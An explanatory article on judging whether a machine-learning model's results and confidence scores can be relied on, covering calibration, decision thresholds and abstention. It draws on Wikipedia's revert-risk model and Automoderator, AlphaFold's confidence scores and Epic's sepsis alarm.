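# Checking whether a model's results can be trusted before people and software rely on them

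## Results, confidence, and who relies on them

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by people. Each run produces a result, such as a label, a forecast, an answer, a proof or the predicted structure of a protein. Some results go to a person, who reads them and decides what to do. Others go to a dependent component, which is a program that takes the model's results as input and acts on them without a person in between. Checking a model before people or software rely on it means finding out how often it errs, on what kinds of input, and whether wrong results come with any warning. The findings apply to a particular use and user, so a model that suits one user can be unfit for another.

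Both people and software rely on one of Wikipedia's models. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the encyclopedia, built it to give each edit a score between 0 and 1 for how likely other editors are to revert (undo) it. Volunteer patrollers can filter the list of recent changes by this score when choosing which edits to look at. A tool called Automoderator also uses the score to revert edits automatically. According to a task description on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public work tracker, Automoderator reverts any edit that scores above a threshold, which each language community sets for itself.

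In May 2025 the foundation's engineers worked out thresholds for the patrollers' filter. For Turkish Wikipedia, which also runs Automoderator, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis* reports a threshold of 0.608, based on 581,675 past edits. The engineers chose it to give a false positive rate of about 15%, meaning that the filter would flag about 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted.

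| | Filter flags the edit | Filter lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Editors reverted it | 55,375 | 10,108 |
| Editors let it stand | 77,423 | 438,769 |

The filter agreed with the editors on 85.0% of edits. A filter that never flagged anything would have agreed on 88.7%, because editors had reverted only 11.3% of the edits. If accuracy were the only measure, the foundation should have discarded the model.

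The filter is still useful to a patroller, who would otherwise have to open about nine edits to find one that deserves reverting. With the filter, the patroller has to open between two and three, because editors had reverted 41.7% of the flagged edits (the filter's precision). The filter also catches 84.6% of all reverted edits (its recall). The same results are alarming for Automoderator, because at a threshold of 0.608, 58% of its reverts would have undone edits that the Turkish editors were content to keep. Accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly flagged edits and missed ones, but these errors matter differently for patrolling and automatic reverting.

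### What a confidence score can mean

The number between 0 and 1 is a confidence score, which is attached to a result and meant to measure how likely the result is to be right, or how close to right it is. The score can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of results that are right at that confidence. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that predicts where a pedestrian might go next. If the software assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of possible destinations, the pedestrian's true destination must be in that set 99% of the time. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right results above wrong ones, regardless of what its numerical values mean.

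Wikimedia's score is fairly good at separating edits that get reverted from those that don't, but it is poorly calibrated. Every flagged edit on Turkish Wikipedia scored at least 0.608, so if the score were calibrated, editors would have reverted more than 60% of them, but they reverted only 41.7%. The gap is wider on Malayalam Wikipedia, where editors reverted 17% of the 4,614 edits that scored above 0.936.

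A small invented example shows how to measure both properties. A model scores ten edits, and afterwards it turns out which ones editors reverted.

| Score | Edits with this score | Reverts among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, where a revert counts as 1 and no revert as 0. Lower is better. The four edits at 0.1 contribute 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. At 0.4, the one revert contributes 0.6² = 0.36 and the other two edits contribute 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. At 0.9, the two reverts contribute 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and the false alarm contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 1.55, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.155.

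The expected calibration error measures only calibration. For each group of edits with similar scores, it takes the gap between the average score and the share of reverts, then averages these gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.1, 0.067 and 0.233, so the error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.13. The result depends on how the edits are grouped. Merging a group that scores too high with one that scores too low lets their errors cancel, although in this example every group scores too high. With three edits in a group, a single revert changes the share by a third, so real estimates need far more data.

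Suppose a forecaster knows only that editors revert three edits in ten, and therefore gives every edit a score of 0.3. All the edits fall into one group, whose average score and share of reverts are both 0.3, so the expected calibration error is zero. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't distinguish one edit from another. The Brier score does reflect this. It is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which is worse than the model's 0.155.

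This is because the Brier score combines three parts. The first measures miscalibration, using the same gaps as before but squared, and is 0.022 for the model. The second measures how far the groups differ from the overall rate of 30%. It is 0.077 for the model and is subtracted, which improves the score. The third depends only on how common reverts are and is 0.21 for both forecasters. The model therefore scores 0.022 − 0.077 + 0.21 = 0.155, and the constant forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21.

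The usual measure of discrimination alone is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reverted edit scores higher than a randomly chosen unreverted one, with ties counting half. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the model gets 18 right, for an area of 18/21 = 0.857. The constant forecaster ties every time and gets 0.5. Dividing all the model's scores by ten would leave the ranking and the 0.857 unchanged but double the expected calibration error to 0.265. Recalibration can repair that kind of damage by mapping old scores onto better ones, but bad ranking is harder to fix. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that hold back when unsure, shows that calibration alone cannot correct ranking errors, because stretching or shrinking a scale leaves the results in the same order.

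All of this assumes a fixed list of possible answers, which a language model writing free text does not have. Many different sentences can give the same answer, and training on human feedback distorts the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that expected calibration error is increasingly insufficient for such models. They also distinguish confidence from uncertainty, which people tend to confuse. They use "confidence" to mean the probability that one specific answer is right, which helps a user accept or reject that answer. Uncertainty is how widely belief spreads over all possible answers, and it matters more when a system has to decide whether to answer at all. Even when a model states a probability correctly, its behaviour may not match. Hu and colleagues cite experiments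 in which models could repeat that a coin lands heads 70% of the time but failed to produce heads at that rate.

### From a probability to an action

Suppose an edit has probability *p* of being bad. Reverting it risks a false alarm, which costs *F*, and since the edit is fine with probability 1 − *p*, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving it alone risks a miss, which costs *M*, so the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *M*. Acting is at least as cheap when

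(1 − *p*) × *F* ≤ *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* ≤ *p* × (*F* + *M*), and so the rule is to act when

*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. At that probability, acting and not acting have the same expected loss, 0.9. Many people find it hard to accept that they should act even on a result with a nine in ten chance of being wrong, but this follows from the losses. A patroller who loses one minute checking a harmless edit and nine minutes cleaning up after a bad one that got through should open every edit with at least a one in ten chance of being bad.

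For Automoderator, by contrast, a wrong revert is worse than a missed one, because it may put off a newcomer who did nothing wrong, while patrollers may still catch a bad edit that the tool misses. In late 2025 the foundation was preparing to offer communities a newer, multilingual version of the model, but it then postponed the rollout to 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator* limits the threshold for this version to between 0.85 and 1. Administrators should start high, for example at 0.99, and lower the threshold as they learn how many of the reverts are wrong. Under the formula, a threshold of 0.99 would mean that a wrong revert is 99 times as bad as a missed one, and 0.85 would mean that it is about six times as bad.

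That reading holds only if the score is a true probability, and in the Malayalam data it is not. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 9 and a miss a loss of 1, so that the threshold for reverting an edit is 0.9. The older model's scores above 0.936 pass that threshold, but only 17% of those edits were actually reverted. Reverting them all would therefore give an average loss of more than 7 per edit, compared with 0.17 for leaving them alone.

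When nobody can confirm that a model's scores are calibrated, engineers tend to use past data to choose a threshold that hits a target rate, as with the 15% for the patrollers' filter. Wikimedia's earlier scoring service, ORES, published a list of such thresholds. Wikimedia Phabricator's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* gives an example in which selecting every English edit with a score above 0.148 should catch 91% of the damaging ones. This method works without calibration, but the choice of target still implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, which nobody has to state.

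There is often a third option. Abstention means that a model or system gives no result, or marks it undecided, because the risk of error is too high. Let *R* be the cost of abstaining, for instance the time of the person who then has to look. Abstaining is cheaper than acting when *R* < (1 − *p*) × *F*, and cheaper than doing nothing when *R* < *p* × *M*. Together these give a band in the middle:

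abstain when *R* / *M* < *p* < 1 − *R* / *F*

This is Chow's rule, after the engineer C. K. Chow. With *F* = 1, *M* = 9 and *R* = 0.45, the system should leave an edit alone below a probability of 0.05, revert it above 0.55, and hand everything in between to a person. The band shrinks as *R*, the penalty for asking, rises, and it vanishes at *R* = 0.9. If both errors carry a penalty of 1, the rule takes its familiar form, which is to abstain when the likelier answer has a probability below 1 − *R*. Designers easily forget that *R* has to include the expected penalty for mistakes by the person who takes over.

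Abstention can also be abused. Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty to deny people service or hide errors. Accuracy stays high, so an outsider who checks only accuracy would miss the manipulation.

### Testing, and what a test leaves out

Every figure so far comes from comparing scores with known outcomes, so it is only as reliable as the data used in the comparison. The minimum is a held-out test, which uses data kept apart from everything used to build the model. For safety-critical systems, the National Academies also want a separate team to draw up its own data requirements and collect its own test data. That team checks whether the builders met the specification (verification) and whether the system they specified suits its purpose (validation).

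External validation tests a model on data from a place or period that had no part in building it. Wikimedia's staff saw the need for it early in 2026. From an analysis of Indonesian Wikipedia, they had estimated that a multilingual score threshold of 0.87 would give about 1% wrong reverts. They then applied that threshold to a week of edits on the Simple English edition, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*. Automoderator would have reverted roughly 500 of 4,508 edits, while all the people and bots on the site had together reverted 509. The staff member who had asked for the comparison doubted that the tool could be right about so many and concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that edition. Nobody had yet reviewed those edits individually, so the comparison strongly suggests that 0.87 can't be used as a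 general threshold but doesn't provide a measured error rate.

Such failures result from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may leave out conditions that occur in practice; they may come from a simulation that differs from reality; or cases that used to be rare may become common. As an example of the third, they give a medical imaging model that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital for veterans.

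A change in how common the cases are is enough to change how often a flag is correct. When the older revert-risk model is set to the same false positive rate of about 15%, its precision, the share of flagged edits that editors had reverted, varies widely between languages. In Turkish, where editors had reverted 11.3% of all edits, precision is 42%. In German, where they had reverted 4.0%, it is 18%, according to figures in Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*. In Urdu, where they had reverted 0.2%, it is 1%, so a patroller would open about a hundred flagged edits to find one that had been reverted. The threshold that gives the 15% rate also varies, from 0.11 in Welsh to 0.94 in Malayalam.

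An average can also hide a group on which the model always fails. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on designing software around unreliable models, describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for driverless trains that is right 99.99% of the time but never recognises a person in a wheelchair. Treating its failures as random, one in every ten thousand inputs, would be a serious mistake.

A silent trial can provide one more check between laboratory testing and real use. The model runs on live data, and its results go into a log that nobody sees and no program acts on. This catches shifts that have already happened, but no test can catch future ones. The National Academies say that some of the assumptions behind a model's test results cannot be checked before deployment.

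### People and programs as users

A patroller can open a flagged edit, check the source it cites, look through the editor's other contributions or ask a colleague. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that people are also often much better than models at handling inputs unlike anything in the training data. A person may notice that forty flagged edits in a row all concern yesterday's election and guess that the model's training data didn't cover the subject.

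But the same chapter describes notification fatigue, where users who see too many prompts ignore them or dismiss them unread. People also anchor on the first number they see, so an edit looks worse to them after they have seen a score of 0.9. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's result despite better evidence. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting results that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Displaying a confidence score does not guarantee this.

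Software that relies on a model's results has neither weakness. Automoderator applies the same threshold however many edits it has checked. But it also repeats its mistakes, because most models return the same result for the same input. A second model trained on the same data is likely to share many of those errors.

A program needs a score with a fixed meaning and a fixed format. Wikimedia's patrol filter met neither requirement during development, and it had no effect when users switched it on. A developer writing on Wikimedia Phabricator thought that the surrounding software needed graded categories such as "maybebad", which the older models supplied, while the new model gave only a yes or no. A person would have asked about an answer in the wrong form, but the software rejected the selection and continued without filtering.

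A program also has only the checks its designers gave it. *Planning for Mistakes* lists several. A guardrail is a fixed limit around the model, such as a list of words that an automatic email reply may never contain. In the doer-checker pattern, a second component monitors the effects of the first. For example, if a model sets a train's speed, a separate controller can use a gyro sensor to detect that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve, and brake. A fallback is a simpler or safer behaviour that the system switches to when it sets a result aside, such as driving slower after a sensor fails. It also helps to make actions reversible, as on Wikipedia, where any editor can undo a wrong revert.

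Many of these checks ultimately depend on people. The setup checklist in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable AutoModerator on tr.wiki* includes a page where Turkish editors report wrong reverts. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, editors reviewed Automoderator's false positives and switched it off.

### What happens to a score on its way to the user

A single revert-risk score can inform a patroller, a program and a community vote. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a vocabulary for describing these uses in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*. They survey systems built around large language models, but the vocabulary fits other models just as well. They argue that an uncertainty signal has no definite meaning until one knows four things: what it is about, what decision it serves, where the system makes it available, and whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. Any of these can change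 when the signal passes between components, or between software and people.

The worked example is an office assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception to buy a laptop. The assistant finds rules for employees but very little on contractors. While drafting an answer, the model has some internal confidence in the draft. The surrounding system stores that confidence as a value and uses it to decide whether to continue. Because support for the answer is weak, the employee sees a warning that the policy seems incomplete on this point and that a human should review the case. Later, someone may count such warnings and record that questions about contractors often need a human. What began as confidence in one draft is then treated as a statement about missing information, and finally about whether the assistant is fit to handle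 a whole class of questions.

Each kind of decision needs something different from the signal. The right-hand column applies the scheme to Wikipedia.

| Decision | What the signal needs, according to Xia and colleagues | On Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A useful ranking | Patrollers pick which edits to open |
| Automatic control | A stable threshold or reliable abstention | Automoderator reverts an edit |
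| Communication | Faithful wording that people can interpret | A patroller reads "likely to be reverted" |
| Release | A clear record of what the evidence covers | A community decides whether to run the tool |

They add a fifth, adaptation over time, which is what administrators do when they start at 0.99 and lower the threshold as they learn.

A signal that works for one row may fail for another, even if the number itself hasn't changed. Xia and colleagues call one such failure role mismatch, where a score good enough for ranking is used to trigger action. Giving Automoderator the patrollers' threshold of 0.608 would be a clear example. In object drift, a score for one thing is treated as a score for another. Reading the revert-risk model's score as the probability of vandalism is an example, because the model estimates whether editors will undo an edit, and they also undo sound edits during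 disputes.

Sending more information with the score, such as a range in place of a single number, might help prevent this. But the survey finds that richer signals are harder to pass between components, because the receiving program must be built to use them, so systems tend to pass the plain number. Xia and colleagues classify these failures but do not count them, so how often they cause harm in working systems remains unknown. There are also no known general conditions under which a calibrated score stays calibrated after other components combine it with their own scores. This gap matters most in long chains, where early errors compound. In the meantime, Xia and colleagues want the contract between components to specify a score's meaning, as it already does its format. They write that a score passed along without its origin and scope should arguably not control anything, and current systems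 rarely enforce such a limit.

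## AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold, a model built by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and gives each prediction several confidence scores. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Determining one structure experimentally can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known protein sequences. AlphaFold uses a protein's sequence and similar sequences from related proteins to predict the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

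The main check before release was a blind test in 2020, in which competing teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had recently solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre; a carbon atom is wider than this error), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

### What the scores measure

The first score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and applies to each residue separately. It estimates another score, the LDDT, which scientists can only calculate once they have an experimental structure. To calculate a residue's LDDT, they take its distances to all residues within 15 Å and find the share that the prediction got right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The LDDT is the average of these four shares. If a residue has 20 such neighbours and the prediction got 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances right, the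 shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, and the LDDT is 77.5. A pLDDT of 90 is therefore a forecast of how closely the residue's surroundings will match an experiment, not a 90% chance of being right.

AlphaFold learns to make this forecast during training, when it predicts proteins whose structures are already known. The true LDDT of each attempt can therefore serve as a training example, as the Australian Protein Design Initiative's *Scores for assessing predicted structures* explains. A small extra network takes the main network's final internal values and outputs a pLDDT, and training penalises the difference between the pLDDT and the true LDDT. Jumper and colleagues tested the score on 10,795 protein chains newer than any in the training data. The best-fitting line was LDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so chains with a pLDDT of 80 had a true score of about 79 on average. The correlation was 0.76,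 so many individual chains were well above or below the line.

The LDDT only uses short distances, so it can be high for a protein whose parts are all correct but in the wrong places. Many proteins consist of compact parts (domains) joined by flexible linkers. The second score, predicted aligned error (PAE), covers how the domains are arranged. It is the error in ångströms that AlphaFold expects in one residue's position when the predicted and true structures are aligned on another residue. *PAE*, a guide from EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, gives the example of a human protein involved in DNA repair. Its two domains appear close together in the predicted structure, but the PAE between them is very high, which means their relative positions are essentially random.

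The third score, ipTM, is for predictions of two or more proteins bound together. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, describe how it condenses the PAE values between proteins into one number. Each value becomes

1 / (1 + (PAE / *d*₀)²)

where *d*₀ is a distance that depends on the length of the proteins. An error of zero gives 1, an error equal to *d*₀ gives 0.5, and an error three times as large gives 0.1. For each residue, AlphaFold averages these numbers over all residues in the other proteins, and ipTM is the highest of the averages. It always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to mistake for a probability.

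### Coloured structures for biologists

Biologists usually see pLDDT as colours on a picture of the protein. Dark blue means a score above 90, light blue 70 to 90, yellow 50 to 70, and orange below 50. According to EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a score above 90 typically means that both the backbone and the side chains (the groups of atoms that branch off it) are accurate. A score between 70 and 90 usually means that the backbone is right but some side chains are misplaced.

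An orange (very low confidence) region may have no fixed shape in nature, or it may have one that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict. A biologist who knows the protein can often guess which. Interpreting high scores also takes background knowledge. For example, AlphaFold predicts with high confidence that part of the human protein 4E-BP2 is a helix, but that part takes this shape only when the protein is bound to a partner. AlphaFold's training data included the bound structure.

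The colours used to show confidence are not fully standard. *Computational modelling of the equine arteritis virus GP5/M Dimer* (2026) shows confident regions in red and doubtful ones in blue. Readers can adjust by checking the caption, but the same ambiguity is more dangerous for software.

### A program that trims, converts and splits

In X-ray crystallography, scientists work out a protein's structure from how a crystal of it scatters X-rays. The measurements lack some of the information needed to do this, called the phases. One way to recover the phases is molecular replacement, in which a program takes a similar structure as a search model and looks for the position in the crystal that best fits the data. AlphaFold's predictions make good search models, but they need some preparation.

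Phenix, a widely used crystallography package, has a program for this. Its documentation, *Processing AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold and other predicted models* by Terwilliger, Millan Nebot and Croll, describes the following steps.

1. Put the pLDDT values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the user doesn't specify the scale, the program infers it from the values.
2. Convert each value into an expected error with the empirical formula error = 1.5 × exp(4 × (0.7 − pLDDT)).
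3. Convert the error into a B-factor, the number that crystallography programs use for how blurred an atom's position is: B = error² × 8π²/3.
4. Remove all residues with a pLDDT below 0.7.
5. Split the remainder into domains, if the user wants this, so that the search can place each one separately.

| pLDDT | Expected error | B-factor | What happens to the residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.67 Å | 12 | Kept, with a high weight |
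| 80 | 1.01 Å | 27 | Kept, with a lower weight |
| 70 | 1.50 Å | 59 | Just kept |
| 50 | 3.34 Å | 293 | Removed |

The conversion is necessary because AlphaFold stores pLDDT in the column where other programs expect the B-factor. A high pLDDT means a reliable position, whereas a high B-factor means an uncertain one. *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE* (Oeffner, Croll and colleagues, 2022) warns that without conversion the most reliable residues get the lowest weight in the search. A program that checked only the file's format would not detect this error, because the format would still be valid.

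The program can use the PAE to split a prediction. It links every pair of residues whose PAE is below 5 Å, with stronger links for lower PAEs, and then looks for groups with many links among themselves. Oeffner and colleagues tried this on a human enzyme of 372 residues. The search failed with the prediction in one piece, but after the program split it in two, the search placed both parts, each within about 1.2 Å of the published structure. Trimming mattered for another human enzyme, exonuclease 5. Its low-scoring loops overlapped with neighbouring copies of the protein in the crystal, so the search rejected the correct position. With the loops removed, the search found that position easily.

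The default settings don't always work. For a bacterial protein called BamA, the PAE method left the prediction in one piece, and the search returned a wrong position. The search succeeded after the researchers used a different splitting method with an adjusted setting. They could tell that the first position was wrong because it explained the X-ray data poorly. AlphaFold is relatively safe to use in crystallography because a bad prediction will usually fit the data poorly. Most programs that act on a model's results have no such independent measurement to check them against.

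### Confident predictions against experimental data

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with recent crystal structures. Its baseline was pairs of crystals in which the same protein was packed differently.

| | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
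|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score clearly separates good regions from bad ones, and the medians are close to the errors that Phenix calculates. But large errors are much more common than the conversion implies. A B-factor treats an atom's position as a bell-shaped cloud around the predicted point. A pLDDT of 90 corresponds to an expected error of 0.67 Å, so fewer than one residue in 100,000 should be more than 2 Å off, but one in ten residues that scored above 90 was. Part of the difference comes from misplaced domains, which pLDDT doesn't cover and splitting can fix. Even so, Terwilliger and colleagues advise users to consider the median error and the share of very large errors, because a single average describes such a distribution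 poorly.

They also checked predicted side chains in 102 structures against experimental maps of where the electrons are. In regions with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed from the published structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the data. Clear contradictions were just as common, at 7%, among the residues that the original publications had discussed by name. These proteins were easier to predict than most, since 86% of their residues scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

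Later work has found that pLDDT is less reliable for some uses. *CONFIDE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) studied molecular glues, small molecules that make two proteins stick together. For predictions of these three-part complexes, the correlation between pLDDT and the error was only 0.42. A score that combined pLDDT with a signal from the model's internal states had a correlation of 0.73.

The effects of mutations on structure are even harder to predict. In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026), Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern assembled 6,967 pairs of a normal protein and a version with one residue changed, all with crystal structures. Every normal protein had at least five structures, which showed how much its shape varies without a mutation. The researchers divided the change around the mutation by this natural variation and compared the result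 with the prediction from AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version. The correlation was about 0.55 across all pairs, but only about 0.2 for the mutations that changed the structure most, because AlphaFold tended to predict something close to the normal shape.

High pLDDT did not identify the better predictions. The correlation was roughly the same at every level of pLDDT, and when Liu and colleagues kept only predictions scoring 90 or more, it fell even faster as the mutations became more disruptive. This makes sense because pLDDT estimates how closely a prediction matches the true structure around each residue, and a predicted mutant can match closely almost everywhere and still miss the small difference that the mutation makes. A biologist who takes dark blue, the color for high pLDDT, as confidence in that difference is misreading the score.

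### Turning ipTM into a probability

DockQ is the usual measure of success for predictions of bound proteins. It compares the predicted contact surface with an experimental one and runs from 0 to 1. By convention, a prediction is acceptable from 0.23, medium from 0.49 and high quality from 0.80. ipTM ranks predictions well by this standard, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.87 and 0.94 in the tests by Sagadinov and colleagues. But laboratories also use fixed ipTM cutoffs to select predictions for further work, and often assume that a high ipTM means a high chance of success.

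A single ipTM score cannot be the probability of success at three different quality thresholds, because fewer of the same predictions reach high quality than acceptable quality. Sagadinov and colleagues therefore use isotonic regression to fit a separate conversion from score to probability for each threshold. This method minimizes the squared error between the probabilities and the observed outcomes, while never assigning a lower probability to a higher score.

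Suppose that experiments have already shown which of eight predicted complexes pass.

| ipTM | Passed | Probability after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No | 0 |
| 0.55 | No | 0 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 1/3 |
| 0.65 | No | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | No | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 0.85 | No | 1/2 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1 |

Each pass starts as a 1 and each failure as a 0, in order of score. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the two merge into a group whose value is the average of its 1s and 0s, and this repeats until the values never fall. The pass at 0.60 comes before two failures, so these three merge into 1/3. The pass at 0.80 and the failure at 0.85 merge into 1/2. Merging creates some ties but otherwise keeps the order of the scores, so the ranking hardly changes.

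Adding up probabilities gives the expected number of successes. The raw ipTM scores add up to 5.55, although only three complexes passed. The new probabilities add up to exactly 3, but they always match the total on the data used for fitting, so a fair test needs other data. Small samples can also make the probabilities unreliable. For example, the probability of 1 at the top of the table comes from a single complex.

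Sagadinov and colleagues used two large datasets. The first covered antibodies bound to their targets. They fitted the conversion on 269,105 AlphaFold 3 predictions for 7,045 complexes and tested it on 62,681 predictions for 1,257 newer complexes. The second dataset held 5,496 predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version for 1,922 complexes of many kinds. They split these complexes into fifths and tested on each fifth in turn after fitting on the other four. The table shows the expected calibration error.

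| Pass mark (DockQ) | Antibodies, raw ipTM | Antibodies, recalibrated | Mixed complexes, raw ipTM | Mixed complexes, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.146 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| 0.49 | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.196 | 0.009 |
| 0.80 | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.443 | 0.012 |

An error of 0.443 is serious for someone planning experiments. For every 100 mixed complexes, adding up the raw scores could overestimate the number of high-quality predictions by as many as 44. After recalibration, the total can be off by only about one. The recalibrated estimates also stayed close to the observed success rates when the researchers selected predictions by an ipTM cutoff or took only the top 50 antibody predictions.

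Predicting DockQ directly doesn't solve the problem. A score called pDockQ2 does this and ranks antibody predictions slightly better than ipTM, but its calibration error on them is 0.028 for the strictest pass mark and 0.193 for the loosest. An expected quality of 0.5 might describe a prediction that is almost certainly mediocre and so has almost no chance of reaching 0.80, or one that is equally likely to be excellent or useless and so has a real chance of reaching it.

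### A conversion that failed on new data

Sagadinov and colleagues then applied the conversion fitted on mixed complexes, unchanged, to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold Database, a public collection of predictions. At two of the three pass marks, it did worse than no conversion.

| Pass mark (DockQ) | Calibration error, raw ipTM | Calibration error, transferred conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
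| 0.49 | 0.092 | 0.163 |
| 0.80 | 0.309 | 0.081 |

The Brier scores show the same pattern. The ranking held up well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 to 0.89 before and after conversion. But the conversion records how often a given ipTM score goes with a good complex, and that frequency had changed.

To correct this, the researchers fitted a new conversion on complexes from the database itself. They tried sets of 5 to 90 complexes, drew 100 sets of each size, and tested on the remaining complexes. For the 0.80 mark, where raw ipTM was furthest off, even the smallest sets clearly improved on the raw score. For the other two marks, it took about 30 complexes to improve the calibration error, and the Brier score improved more slowly. On antibodies, 50 predictions were enough to beat raw ipTM at every mark, and going beyond 500 to 1,000 added little. These figures look somewhat better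 than they should, because several predictions of the same complex tend to succeed or fail together and so provide less information than predictions of separate complexes would.

Thirty examples is a small sample, but each one requires an experimentally determined structure. These structures already exist for well-studied protein families, but a laboratory studying a new family might have to spend years producing them, with only the ranking to rely on in the meantime.

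That is often enough for a biologist. Someone who can afford to test fifty complexes takes the fifty with the highest scores, checks the colours and the PAE plot for warnings, and drops any that make no biological sense. Knowing that 20 rather than 35 are likely to work would help with the budget, but it wouldn't change which ones to test first.

A program that decides by itself how many predictions to pass on needs the probability that each one meets its pass mark. Suppose a wasted experiment is as bad as a missed complex, so the program should order an experiment when the probability is at least 0.5. In the small example above, all eight raw scores reach 0.5, so the program would order eight experiments and waste five. With the recalibrated probabilities, it would select the top three, waste one experiment and miss one good complex.

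The program should also use these probabilities only for proteins already known to bind. All 304 database complexes in the test were pairs that experiments had shown to bind. The benchmark they came from also contained 250 pairs that don't interact, but Sagadinov and colleagues left these out because they have no true contact surface to compare a prediction with. A program searching for unknown partners would meet many pairs that never bind, so it would need a conversion fitted on data that include such pairs.

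## A hospital sepsis alarm tested after it was in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment improves survival, so hospitals want to detect sepsis early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic health record software many US hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff before a patient develops the condition. More than half of US hospitals adopted the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and many started using it before independent researchers had properly tested it.

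The model reads vital signs, laboratory results and other data from a patient's record and calculates a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the threshold score at which an alarm goes off. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. If the score were a true probability, choosing 6 under the cost-based rule would mean treating a missed case as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

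Epic developed the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. The company reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

### The Michigan test

In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by the physician Andrew Wong published an external validation of the model, which had been built without Michigan data. The team compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the area under the curve was 0.63, far below Epic's figure. The table below is based on the study's published counts at a threshold of 6.

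| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alarm caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. It stayed off in 29,775 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, so its specificity was 83%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays.

These three numbers determine the alarm's precision, which medical researchers call its positive predictive value. Out of 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis, and the alarm catches 33% of them, or 23. It also goes off for 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, or 158. In total it flags 181 patients, about 18%, and about one in eight of those flagged has sepsis. The full counts give a similar result, 843 of 6,971, or 12.1%.

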